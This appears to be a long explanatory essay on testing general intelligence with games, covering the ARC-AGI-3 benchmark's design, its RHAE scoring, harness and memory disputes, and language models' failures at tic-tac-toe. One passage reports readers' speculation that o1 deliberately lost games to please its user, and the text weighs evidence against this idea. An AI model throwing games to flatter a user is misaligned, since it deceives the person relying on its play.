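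He has not said how wide the scope must be. Unless that is settled in advance, a defender of the definition can always answer a success by pointing to tasks outside the test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been more specific. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage named ten tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) recounts. Marcus later agreed, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the result was impressive but no proof of AGI, and said the key question was how robust the ability is. People who announce that AGI has arrived can be just as vague. AGI Society notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both did so that September without giving a definition or a test.

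### When experience costs almost nothing

A program can play 50,000 games of tic-tac-toe in less time than a child takes to play ten. If it can gain experience that quickly, why should it matter how much it needs?

Whether a program learned its skill doesn't matter to someone who only wants a tic-tac-toe player. Some researchers go further and say that intelligence doesn't require learning at all. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) considers a language model that reliably answers a certain kind of problem, then has its parameters frozen so that it can never learn again. Under the paper's definition, the model is still intelligent in that domain, and the speed of acquiring skill is a separate dimension. The dispute is partly about the word "intelligence", since both sides can agree that the frozen model is skilled and will not adapt.

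The practical disagreement is about situations where experience isn't available. Games are unusual in having exact simulators that take little compute to run. Nobody can practice on 50,000 versions of a new disease or the first week in a new job before the real one arrives, and past records help less as conditions change. A system that needs vast experience will do well where it is available and badly elsewhere, so its score at a game is a poor guide to how it will do when experience is scarce. The objection does show that the importance of efficiency depends on the task. As simulators cover more of the world, training on vast experience will produce skill at more tasks.

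Experience is also only one of the resources a system uses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's puzzles, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in cost efficiency by more than a factor of 1,000. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes dividing the gain in competence by the combined cost of data, energy, development and time, then multiplying by a measure of how well the system keeps itself going. The self-taught program might compare better with the child on this measure, since the child's years of growing up could count as development. Chollet's formula includes what the child learned in those years as priors, but not how long the learning took.

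### Priors that nobody can measure

The numbers for the three players are invented because nobody can calculate the real ones. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, and nobody can list everything a child knows about lines and opponents. A language model's prior knowledge is even harder to measure, since its training may include thousands of pages about tic-tac-toe. Chollet accepts that measuring priors exactly is impractical.

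The formula also has difficulty with tic-tac-toe. Like the Legg–Hutter measure, it ignores running time, and a few lines of minimax code can play the game perfectly once the rules are known. In the formula's strict sense, then, anyone who understands the rules already has almost the whole solution, and the child's priors should be close to 1. The informal argument handles this example better than the formula, which largely overlooks the child's achievement of finding good moves without searching the whole game.

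Chollet proposes controlling these quantities rather than measuring them. A test should state which priors it assumes, and people and machines should be able to share them. His short list, taken from developmental psychology, covers what people seem to have from birth or soon after: a sense of objects, of agents with goals, of small numbers and of simple geometry. The test tasks should be new to the developers, and every test-taker should get the same amount of practice. Testers can then compare systems without measuring their priors, although a model trained on most of the internet still has far more prior knowledge than the list allows.

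*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that learning efficiency is inexact, because it presupposes a constant rate of learning and most things worth learning have no definite endpoint. The first objection does not apply to the formula, which measures what a system needed to reach a set level of skill, not how steadily it got there. The second matters more, because the choice of level can decide the ranking. Suppose one program needs 20 games to learn to draw 80 per cent of its games and 5,000 to draw all of them, while another needs 100 and 200. The first program is more efficient if the level is set at 80 per cent, but the second is more efficient if it is set at 100 per cent.

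A rougher measure uses money in place of experience. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) gave language models chances to learn from playing chess, Go and Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board, and compared their improvement with what the learning cost. Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level of play, but GPT-5.6 Sol learned most efficiently, gaining an estimated 298 percentage points per $1,000, against 57 for Fable 5. Real systems can therefore rank differently on skill than on how efficiently they acquire it, as Chollet's argument predicts. The figures depend on what companies charge and on where the fitted learning curves level off, and the paper warns against reading them as a universal ranking.

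### A yardstick made for people

Tic-tac-toe is equivalent to a game in which two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three magic square whose lines are exactly the winning sets. A child would find the number version much harder, because people see lines at a glance but have to work out sums. A program that receives each position as a list of nine entries might learn both versions equally fast. How efficiently the child appears to learn therefore depends on whether the tester draws the grid.

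The strongest reason to doubt that the definition captures intelligence in general is that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives this warning and points out that the comparison is with an ordinary human facing a novel puzzle. Yann LeCun and colleagues argue that human intelligence was never general. Their example is that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*).

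Chollet concedes most of this. No learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, so he thinks intelligence has to be relative to some scope, and the human scope is the one people understand and care about. As an example of how narrow that scope is, he notes that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He says his measure is of human-like intelligence, and a machine that quickly learned things people cannot learn might score badly on it. LeCun and colleagues would drop the human comparison, but they also want to judge AI by how quickly and reliably it gains new competence. They disagree with Chollet about the range of tasks, but neither side would treat a high score at one fixed game as good evidence of intelligence.

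### Turning a game back into a test

If developers can produce success at a fixed game by giving a system enough help, that success is weak evidence of intelligence. Games can still be useful tests, because the evidence is stronger when testers know that a system had little help. Ten games by a learner with a known history can therefore be better evidence than a perfect record from a program whose developers won't explain how they built it.

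Chollet suggests making tests of this kind by modifying existing games. Developers would train their systems on some versions, and testers would use other, secret versions and limit practice. In tic-tac-toe, the testers might enlarge the grid, change which patterns win or make a completed line lose, and let each player discover the change from the results of ten practice games. If a completed line lost, the stored table would keep completing lines and losing. The self-taught program would probably do the same for a long time, since it learned from 50,000 games in which completing a line won. A child might well notice the change after two or three defeats, and the scores alone would then distinguish the three players.

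## Unfamiliar games scored by speed of learning

Changing the rules of tic-tac-toe tests learning only until players have seen the new version. Testing many systems over many months requires a supply of new games, a way to keep most of them secret, and a score for how quickly a player learns each one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the best-known benchmark of this kind, which François Chollet designed for the ARC Prize Foundation. Its games are small, and people can finish most in a few minutes. The best score by an AI model rose from below 1 per cent in March 2026 to 100 per cent in November, although better models account for only part of that rise.

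### A game without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may be able to use five keys, undo an action or select a cell. The game waits for each action, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. AI systems get only a short prompt telling them that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to format their replies.

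In LS20, one of the published games, the player carries a symbol to a goal, and the symbol has to match a target. Some markers rotate the symbol and others change its colour. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. A new player has to learn all of this by trial and error.

Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The first level is deliberately easy, so random key presses sometimes solve it. In LS20 the chance is one in 355. The designers generally wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Random play does much better at tic-tac-toe, where MENACE, before any training, avoided losing to a perfect player in about a quarter of its games.

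The designers also limited what players need to know beforehand. The games rely on Chollet's short list of priors, but with everyday physics replacing small numbers. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on an earlier contest, children typically acquire such knowledge before the age of four. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go".

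The designers checked that the games differed enough by comparing the programs needed to solve them. Two games had too much in common if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Mastering one game should therefore give a system only limited help with the next.

### Public and private games

The benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, which serve as a demonstration. Another 55 are only semi-private because the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, which creates a small risk of leaks. It keeps the last 55 fully private for its annual contest. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics.

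The foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying moves that people had made. Like the stored table for tic-tac-toe, the program learns nothing. The official leaderboard therefore leaves out public-set scores. A high score on the public games may still come from real learning, but establishing that requires an account of how the system works.

### What the human baseline means

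The foundation recruited 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a San Francisco test centre. Ten people tried each game. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they finished. A typical attempt took seven or eight minutes.

The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them.

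For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions used by the people who completed it, or the higher of the middle two counts if the number of people is even. People who got stuck don't affect this figure, so on the last level of a hard game it may be based on only two people. The human score is 100 per cent by definition, but a randomly chosen member of the public would almost certainly average less.

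### The scoring formula

The score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), compares an AI's number of actions with this human baseline. It counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

```
level score:  S = min(1.15, h/a)²

game score:   E = the smaller of
                  (Σ w·S over completed levels) / (Σ w over all levels)
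                  (Σ w over completed levels)   / (Σ w over all levels)
```

Here *h* is the human action count for a level, *a* is the AI's count, and the weight *w* is the level's number, so the third level counts three times as much as the first. The final score is the average over all the games.

Suppose a game has three levels and a system clears the first two:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
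|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | – | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The system scores (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) / 6, or 37.5 per cent. The second line of the game score caps the result at 3/6, or 50 per cent, for anyone who clears only these two levels. The cap does not affect the score here, but it would if the system had been much faster than people on both levels.

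Squaring penalises extra actions heavily. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes five times as many gets 4 per cent, at which point the testers stop the run to save money. A system can therefore have some success and still score very low. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent in March. If every game had six levels, a model could get that score by finishing the first level at human speed in about six of the 55 semi-private games and failing every other level.

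A system can get a perfect score without matching people on every level, because extra speed on later levels can offset slow play earlier. In the three-level game, a system could take twice as many actions as people on the first level and still score 100 per cent if it was at least 15 per cent more efficient than them on the other two.

The rules have also changed slightly. The Decoder reported that, at launch in March, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and a system got no credit for beating it. The April version is more lenient on both points, but the leading models scored below 1 per cent under both versions.

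### From below 1 per cent to 100

ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and the models' written reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* gives examples of these early failures. In one game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never inferred from this that it should aim the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took LS20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted its moves on that theory.

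Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results from the official leaderboard and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's end-of-year results.

| Released or tested in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
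| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Many smaller models still do badly. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 96.5 per cent on the original puzzles and 81.7 per cent on their successor, ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.6 per cent on the games. The puzzles show the player a few worked examples, while in the games the player gets evidence only by choosing what to try. Inkling 2 Small seems much better at learning from examples than at gathering its own evidence, though part of the difference may come from the harness.

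The annual contest uses the fully private games. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent. The runner-up finished 1.4 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. All the winning programs are open source and run without an internet connection, so reaching this level no longer requires a commercial model. But the teams built their programs for this contest, so the results are better evidence that people can build a program that learns ARC-AGI-3 games well than that such a program has general intelligence.

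### Memory between moves

The two columns in the table differ in what information the model retains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that in the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

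The difference became a public dispute in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent in a harness that discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI then ran the same model with its reasoning retained and its history condensed, and reported 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet responded that software made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, is not allowed, but that general settings every customer can use are acceptable if testers report them along with the cost.

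This line is sensible because keeping a record of its own thoughts gives a model no information about any game. A person who forgot after each move why they had made it would also learn slowly, even if they reasoned well. The Provider Adapter result is therefore probably the better measure of how quickly the whole system learns. The standard harness is still useful because it is the same for every company's models, and ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should be able to cope with it.

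Comparing scores across the two columns can mislead. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a claim that it had saturated the benchmark, scoring 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score with the standard harness.

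Once a model had worked out a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people or better. With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. In the standard harness, it made up a shorthand for each game and used it in its notes to record where objects were, how they affected one another and which actions to take next.

The score measures how much experience of a game a system needs, which is what Chollet wanted, but it leaves out how much computation the system uses to keep that amount low. A system that evaluates thousands of possibilities before each move gets the same score as one that chooses the same moves immediately. The score also leaves out money. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per attempt, plus the bonus for finishing.

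### Writing the rules down as a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, published in September, built a harness that goes much further than preserving memory. It makes the model write its theory of a game as a computer program, which the harness can then check. The method has four parts:

1. The model writes a program that takes the current state and an action and predicts what will appear next.
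2. The harness runs every move made so far through the program and reports any wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct it.
3. The model chooses a target, such as finishing the level or setting up an experiment, and the harness searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches it. These imagined moves don't count as actions.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

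On one level of LS20, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. The harness cancelled the rest of the plan, and the model had to add a rule about colour. Zeng and colleagues also ran a version without the fourth part. On another level of the same game, that version treated a refuelling station as reusable. It continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, went back to the empty station and ran out of energy.

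Three models, in four configurations, played the 25 public games. For comparison, the same models were also run in ordinary coding software, Claude Code or Codex, where they could also keep notes and run programs.

| Model | Coding software, public games | Schema, public games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
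| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

In the official harness, the same configurations scored between 1.2 and 20.2 per cent on these games. With Schema, Fable 5 finished all 25 and used 57 per cent as many actions as the human baseline.

Each part of the method contributed to the score. On the ten longest games, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 per cent with the complete harness. The score fell to 62.3 per cent without the check against past moves, 59.2 without the search, 58.8 when the model described its theory in prose instead of code, and 52.4 without the check during play. In one level, where the player fits pieces together by their connectors, the prose version kept re-examining how the connectors worked and took 1,219 actions, compared with 279 for the full system.

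The version without search shows that discovering the rules of a game and playing it well are separate achievements. On the fifth level of LS20, the model's program had correctly predicted all 252 moves up to that point, but the model still took 233 actions, against 65 with search, because it planned its routes itself instead of using search. Once a system has an accurate program for an unfamiliar game, the game becomes much like tic-tac-toe for a minimax program, because the rules are known and only search remains. RHAE combines both achievements in one number, so you can't tell from a low score which was missing.

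Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use their knowledge. That seems right for the public games. But these scores shouldn't be compared with those on the official leaderboard, because the private games are harder and harness builders can't see them. Before launch, the foundation had recognized the danger that a harness might work only on games its builders had seen. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested these harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. The harnesses produced excellent results on some of those games and no improvement on others.

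Other public-set results have similar weaknesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several systems that score 99 or 100 per cent, most of which also write and test a program for each game. Their developers report these scores, and the foundation doesn't normally check them. Supporting software doesn't guarantee a high score, however. OpenClaw, a general agent harness that the foundation adapted and gave memory and tools for running code, scored only 5.2 per cent.

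### Seeing a game and learning it

A model may fail at a picture-based game because it can't learn the rules or because it can't make out what is on the screen. DiG-bench, which Battleday and colleagues released in August 2026, removes the pictures. Zeng and colleagues write that it presents each game as short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. The player still has to discover the rules and how to win, with few lives and a limited number of steps. In one game, the player tests strings against a hidden rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake.

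The benchmark also includes text imitations of five ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared all five, although its preview version had scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March. This suggests that it had struggled more with reading the grids, or keeping track of a long series of them, than with working out rules.

The evidence isn't conclusive. The official score came from private games, while anyone recreating a game as text would presumably choose a public one. Clearing a game is also easier than clearing it in as few actions as people take. And converting a game to text can solve part of the problem for the player. If a letter stands for a block made of 20 coloured cells, whoever wrote the text version has already decided that those cells are one object. A stronger experiment would give the same model the same games in both their original and text forms and count its actions.

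The foundation's researchers drew the opposite conclusion about vision. They argued that perception could not be what limited the models, because Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game with a harness from a team at Duke University. But that harness let the model inspect earlier frames with Python code, which can list the cells that changed colour, so the model may have succeeded without needing to see them. Both results fit the simpler explanation that the early scores understated how well models could learn when given the information in a manageable form.

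But text doesn't make learning easy. The strongest model that Battleday and colleagues tested won 71.4 per cent of the DiG-bench games, but only 40 per cent of those in the two hardest of its seven tiers. At least one person solved every game at the first attempt. Newer models have narrowed the gap. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort won 19 of the 21 public games in the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. At medium effort, Schema raised wins from 11 to 19 and cut lives lost from 96 to 34.

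### Rules stated once

The proposed Gardner test gives the player the rules of an unfamiliar game only at the start, and the player must then follow them exactly. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the player doesn't have to work out the goal. General game playing also provides the rules, but lets the player consult them at any time.

Stating the rules once makes memory and consistency part of the test. Suppose the game is tic-tac-toe, except that nobody may mark a square next to the opponent's last move. A model trained on thousands of ordinary games might explain the new rule perfectly and then break it five turns later out of habit. An observer would notice the illegal move at once, whereas a weak move can be hard to interpret. The test is less useful for judging exploration, since the player has no rules to discover. A conventional program could also do very well at small games by translating the rules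 into code and searching through possible moves, as general game players do, without being able to learn from experience.

### Training on similar games

Keeping the games secret prevents a system from memorising them, but not from practising on others like them. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, little in the real test may be new to the model. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' correct colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although its prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

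The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones partly to prevent this. It is uncertain whether that was enough. The clearest early case was Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the foundation attributed its success to stronger logical reasoning. But Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, and could have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, found a much smaller improvement there. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though the results can't show what data Anthropic used.

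GPT-6 Astra's results on DiG-bench, however, offer some evidence that its ability to learn new games is not confined to one format. It won 19 of the 21 games in the basic harness, and the games look nothing like coloured grids. They also appeared in August, probably too late to shape much of the training of a model that came out on 2 September. The model's ability could still depend on practice with many other games in which the player has to find hidden rules.

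That kind of practice isn't cheating, since people who have played many video games also learn new ones faster. But it makes the score harder to interpret, because RHAE, unlike Chollet's formula, doesn't account for the knowledge a system starts with. Two models that each learn a game in 50 actions get the same RHAE score, even if one trained on a million similar games and the other on none.

The list of shared priors doesn't solve this problem, because it limits only the knowledge the games require, and players can bring more. The San Francisco participants probably knew that games have levels, that keys move things and that a shrinking bar is a bad sign. A four-year-old might not know any of this. Models bring far more knowledge, although GPT-5.5's confusion over Breakout shows that this can hurt as well as help. Nobody can make these starting points equal, so "human-level" on this benchmark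 means using as few actions as people with ordinary experience, rather than learning as well as they would from the same starting point.

### How wide a range of games

Even a fair score would cover only one kind of game. ARC Prize said its earlier test does not measure general intelligence because its domain is limited, and it reasons similarly about the games. The games have a tightly bounded format, rules that involve no chance, and a definite end to each level. Much of what people learn outside games has none of these features. A person starting a new job, for instance, may get different results from the same action on different days and may never be told whether they have succeeded.

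AI GameStore, a benchmark from February 2026, tries to cover a wider range of games. Chollet left the scope open, and AI GameStore proposes all the games that people could make for other people to play. It argues that because people design games to be learnable and enjoyable, the whole range of possible games should draw on most human abilities. A system that could learn any of them as well as a person with the same experience would have something close to human general intelligence.

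Nobody can test a system on every possible game, so the researchers took a sample. They started from the most popular titles on Apple's App Store and the computer game store Steam, then used language models to produce 100 simplified versions in a standard format, with people checking the results. Seven leading models that can process images played each game for a short period. Even the best models scored less than 10 per cent of the human average on most of the games. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaved.

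In the seven months after these results, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 per cent to nearly 100, so models released since then might do much better on AI GameStore too. The sample is also narrower than the argument behind it, since bestselling games are a small part of all the games people could make. They resemble one another because companies copy what sells, and many people and models will already know the originals. A benchmark of popular games therefore covers more of what people play than ARC-AGI-3 does, but its games are less certain to be new to the player.

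Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones.

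## What failure at a simple game shows

By November 2026 the best language models could learn many of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people. About two years earlier, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had lost game after game of tic-tac-toe to the same strategy. Inferring from such a failure that a system lacks general intelligence, whatever else it can do, assumes that abilities form a cumulative scale with simple games near the bottom. This is reasonable for people, since anyone who can solve olympiad mathematics problems can learn to draw at tic-tac-toe in a few minutes. Deep Blue had already shown that the assumption can fail for machines, but IBM built it only to play chess. Language models' defeats are harder to dismiss because the models can explain the rules of tic-tac-toe and describe the right strategy.

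### TTT-Bench

*TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence for the inference. It tested reasoning models on 412 questions about tic-tac-toe and three variants, and compared the results with the models' scores in mathematics. Each question states the rules in words, lists the moves so far and asks where one player should go next. The researchers invented the three variants, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

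A program produced the questions and the answer key:

1. It generated positions after a fixed number of moves, four or five in ordinary tic-tac-toe. It discarded those where someone had already won or where the last player to move already had two threats.
2. If the player to move could win at once, the winning squares were the answers.
3. If not, and the opponent was threatening to win, the answer was the blocking square.
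4. Otherwise the answers were the squares that created two threats at once, known as a fork. The program left out positions that offered none of these.

Mishra and colleagues tested 26 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and took 16 answers to each question. Two frontier models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, answered each question once. The table compares their scores with those on MATH 500, a set of high-school problems, and AIME 2024, a much harder competition.

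| Test | What the player needs | Average of 26 models | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Three in a line | 59.9% | 79.6% | 88.9% |
| Double grid | Three in a line on either of two grids that share a column | 45.3% | 83.0% | 72.0% |
| Squares | Four points forming a small upright or tilted square on a 5×5 board | 40.9% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Cubes | Four corners on one plane of either of two adjacent cubes | 39.6% | 52.2% | 58.9% |
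| MATH 500 | – | 87.8% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| AIME 2024 | – | 51.3% | 79.6% | 79.8% |

Across the four games, the 26 models averaged 41 points below their MATH 500 scores and 5 points below their AIME scores. Mishra and colleagues conclude that models that excel at hard mathematics often fail at games that people find easy from a young age. They did not test any people, however, and the cube game may not be easy for someone who has only a written description.

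The gap with AIME also does not hold across all games and model sizes. On ordinary tic-tac-toe, the models scored 8.56 points higher than on AIME. The ten models with 32 billion parameters averaged 63.8 per cent across all four games, the same as on AIME. The two frontier models averaged six or seven points lower on the games, but they answered only about 100 questions per game, once each, so chance alone could move any of their scores by several points.

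Percentages on such different tests are hard to compare. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless, while a player who picks a free square at random will get at least a fifth of the ordinary tic-tac-toe questions right. This makes the average of 59.9 per cent worse than it looks. The smallest model in one family, s1.1-1.5B, scored 4.5 per cent, far below chance. Poor choice of moves can't easily explain that, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

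The answer key has a fault too. In the first example that Mishra and colleagues print, X is to play in this position:

```
 X | O | O
---+---+---
 D | E | F
---+---+---
 G | X | I
```

The answer key accepts G and I, which each create a fork, but D also wins. X at D threatens to complete the left-hand column, so O has to take G, which threatens the diagonal through E. X then blocks at E and threatens to win at both F and I, and O can stop only one. Minimax gives all three squares the same value, yet a model that found the deeper win at D would have been marked wrong. The problem with the cube questions is that they don't mention that a plane can cut diagonally through a cube, and in one published answer a model considered only the faces.

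The scoring can also be too generous. A model called LIMO correctly chose a forking square, but its written reasoning missed its winning reply and concluded that the opponent could still force a draw.

The questions about blocking are more reliable because any other move loses at once. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 93.3 per cent on MATH 500, but in ordinary tic-tac-toe it missed almost a third of the blocks and an eighth of the immediate wins, and errors in the answer key don't explain those mistakes.

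### Defeats in conversation and in tournaments

The o1 report is informal. A LessWrong user, RohanS, played the model repeatedly in one conversation and won every time by creating a fork. RohanS urged o1 to avoid its earlier mistakes, but its changes seemed random, and some only mirrored moves that had already failed. When o1 finally played well, RohanS deliberately left a column open and made another fork. The model conceded, although it could have won on its next move.

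Readers suggested that o1 might not perceive diagonals properly, that it was losing to please the user, or that a conversation full of defeats was prompting it to lose again. One reader got the same result after telling the model that this was a test of a game-playing program and asking for the best possible play, which is evidence against the idea that it was trying to please. A failure to look ahead is unlikely to explain the concession, since the win was one move away. The concession fits better with the idea that earlier defeats prompted another, though a single conversation isn't enough to confirm this.

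Language models had already played poorly in tournaments. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (Topsakal, Edell and Harper, 2024) reports a tournament in which seven language models played one another and a random player. When the prompt listed the occupied squares, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 89 per cent of its games as first player but only 17 per cent as second. When it received a picture of the board instead, illegal moves disqualified it in about half of its games.

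Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Player*, ran three round-robin tournaments among 20 models. Perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, filling all nine squares, but the models' games lasted about seven moves on average. The wins also formed cycles, in which one model beat a second, the second beat a third, and so on back to the first. The largest cycle in a tournament typically included 19 of the 20 models.

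### How the models of 2026 play

By 2026 the best models had almost stopped losing at tic-tac-toe. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had nine models play 100 games each against a minimax program. They also disguised the game in several ways. In one version, the magic-square game, players need three numbers that add up to 15. Another adds 5 to every number, so the target becomes 30. A third turns the numbers into jumps across a river. The last four columns give the share of moves that were optimal, excluding positions where every move was equally good.

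| Model | Draws in 100 ordinary games | Ordinary game | Numbers 1–9 | Numbers 6–14 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 98.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91 | 95.7% | 100% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 91 | 95.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 90 | 94.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 72.1% |
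| GPT-5 mini | 84 | 92.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80 | 90.1% | 90.1% | 77.9% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 76 | 88.0% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% |

Stronger models have come out since. But even among these nine, one drew every game, and another lost only once.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and try to line up four. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each beat a random player in all ten of their games, then lost all ten against a program that used Monte Carlo tree search. Each model made about ten moves per game before losing, whereas a perfectly played game lasts 41 moves, counting both players. Gemini 3.1 Pro's perfect play at tic-tac-toe therefore did not carry over to a somewhat larger game of the same type.

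### Why a model might lose

Part of the difficulty is reading the board. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small language models on tic-tac-toe. On the same positions, their best model chose correctly 73 per cent of the time when the prompt described the board in sentences, but only 44 per cent when it drew the board in text characters.

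Rada and Lisý's results support the same conclusion. Seven of the nine models did better with the numbers 1 to 9 than with the grid and none did worse, whereas a child probably would do worse. Rada and Lisý suggest that the models knew the magic square from their training. That can't be the whole explanation, because four models also did better with the numbers 6 to 14, where they recognised the game far less often. Adding three numbers may be easier for a language model than finding a diagonal in text.

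Losing track of the position is a less likely cause of failure in most of these tests. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the formal rules of 35 games, a position and the players' next moves, and asked for the position that would follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro was completely right 95.6 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 31.3 per cent. Accuracy fell when the models had to work through several moves. If errors were independent, a model with 95.6 per cent accuracy at each step would have the correct position after nine steps only about two times in three.

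Many of the 35 games are far more complicated than tic-tac-toe, so the figure for tic-tac-toe is probably higher. The tournaments by Topsakal and colleagues also gave the model the current board before every move, so it didn't have to remember it. Mistakes in tracking the board could matter more in TTT-Bench, where the model has to rebuild the board from a list of moves, or when a model imagines how a game might continue.

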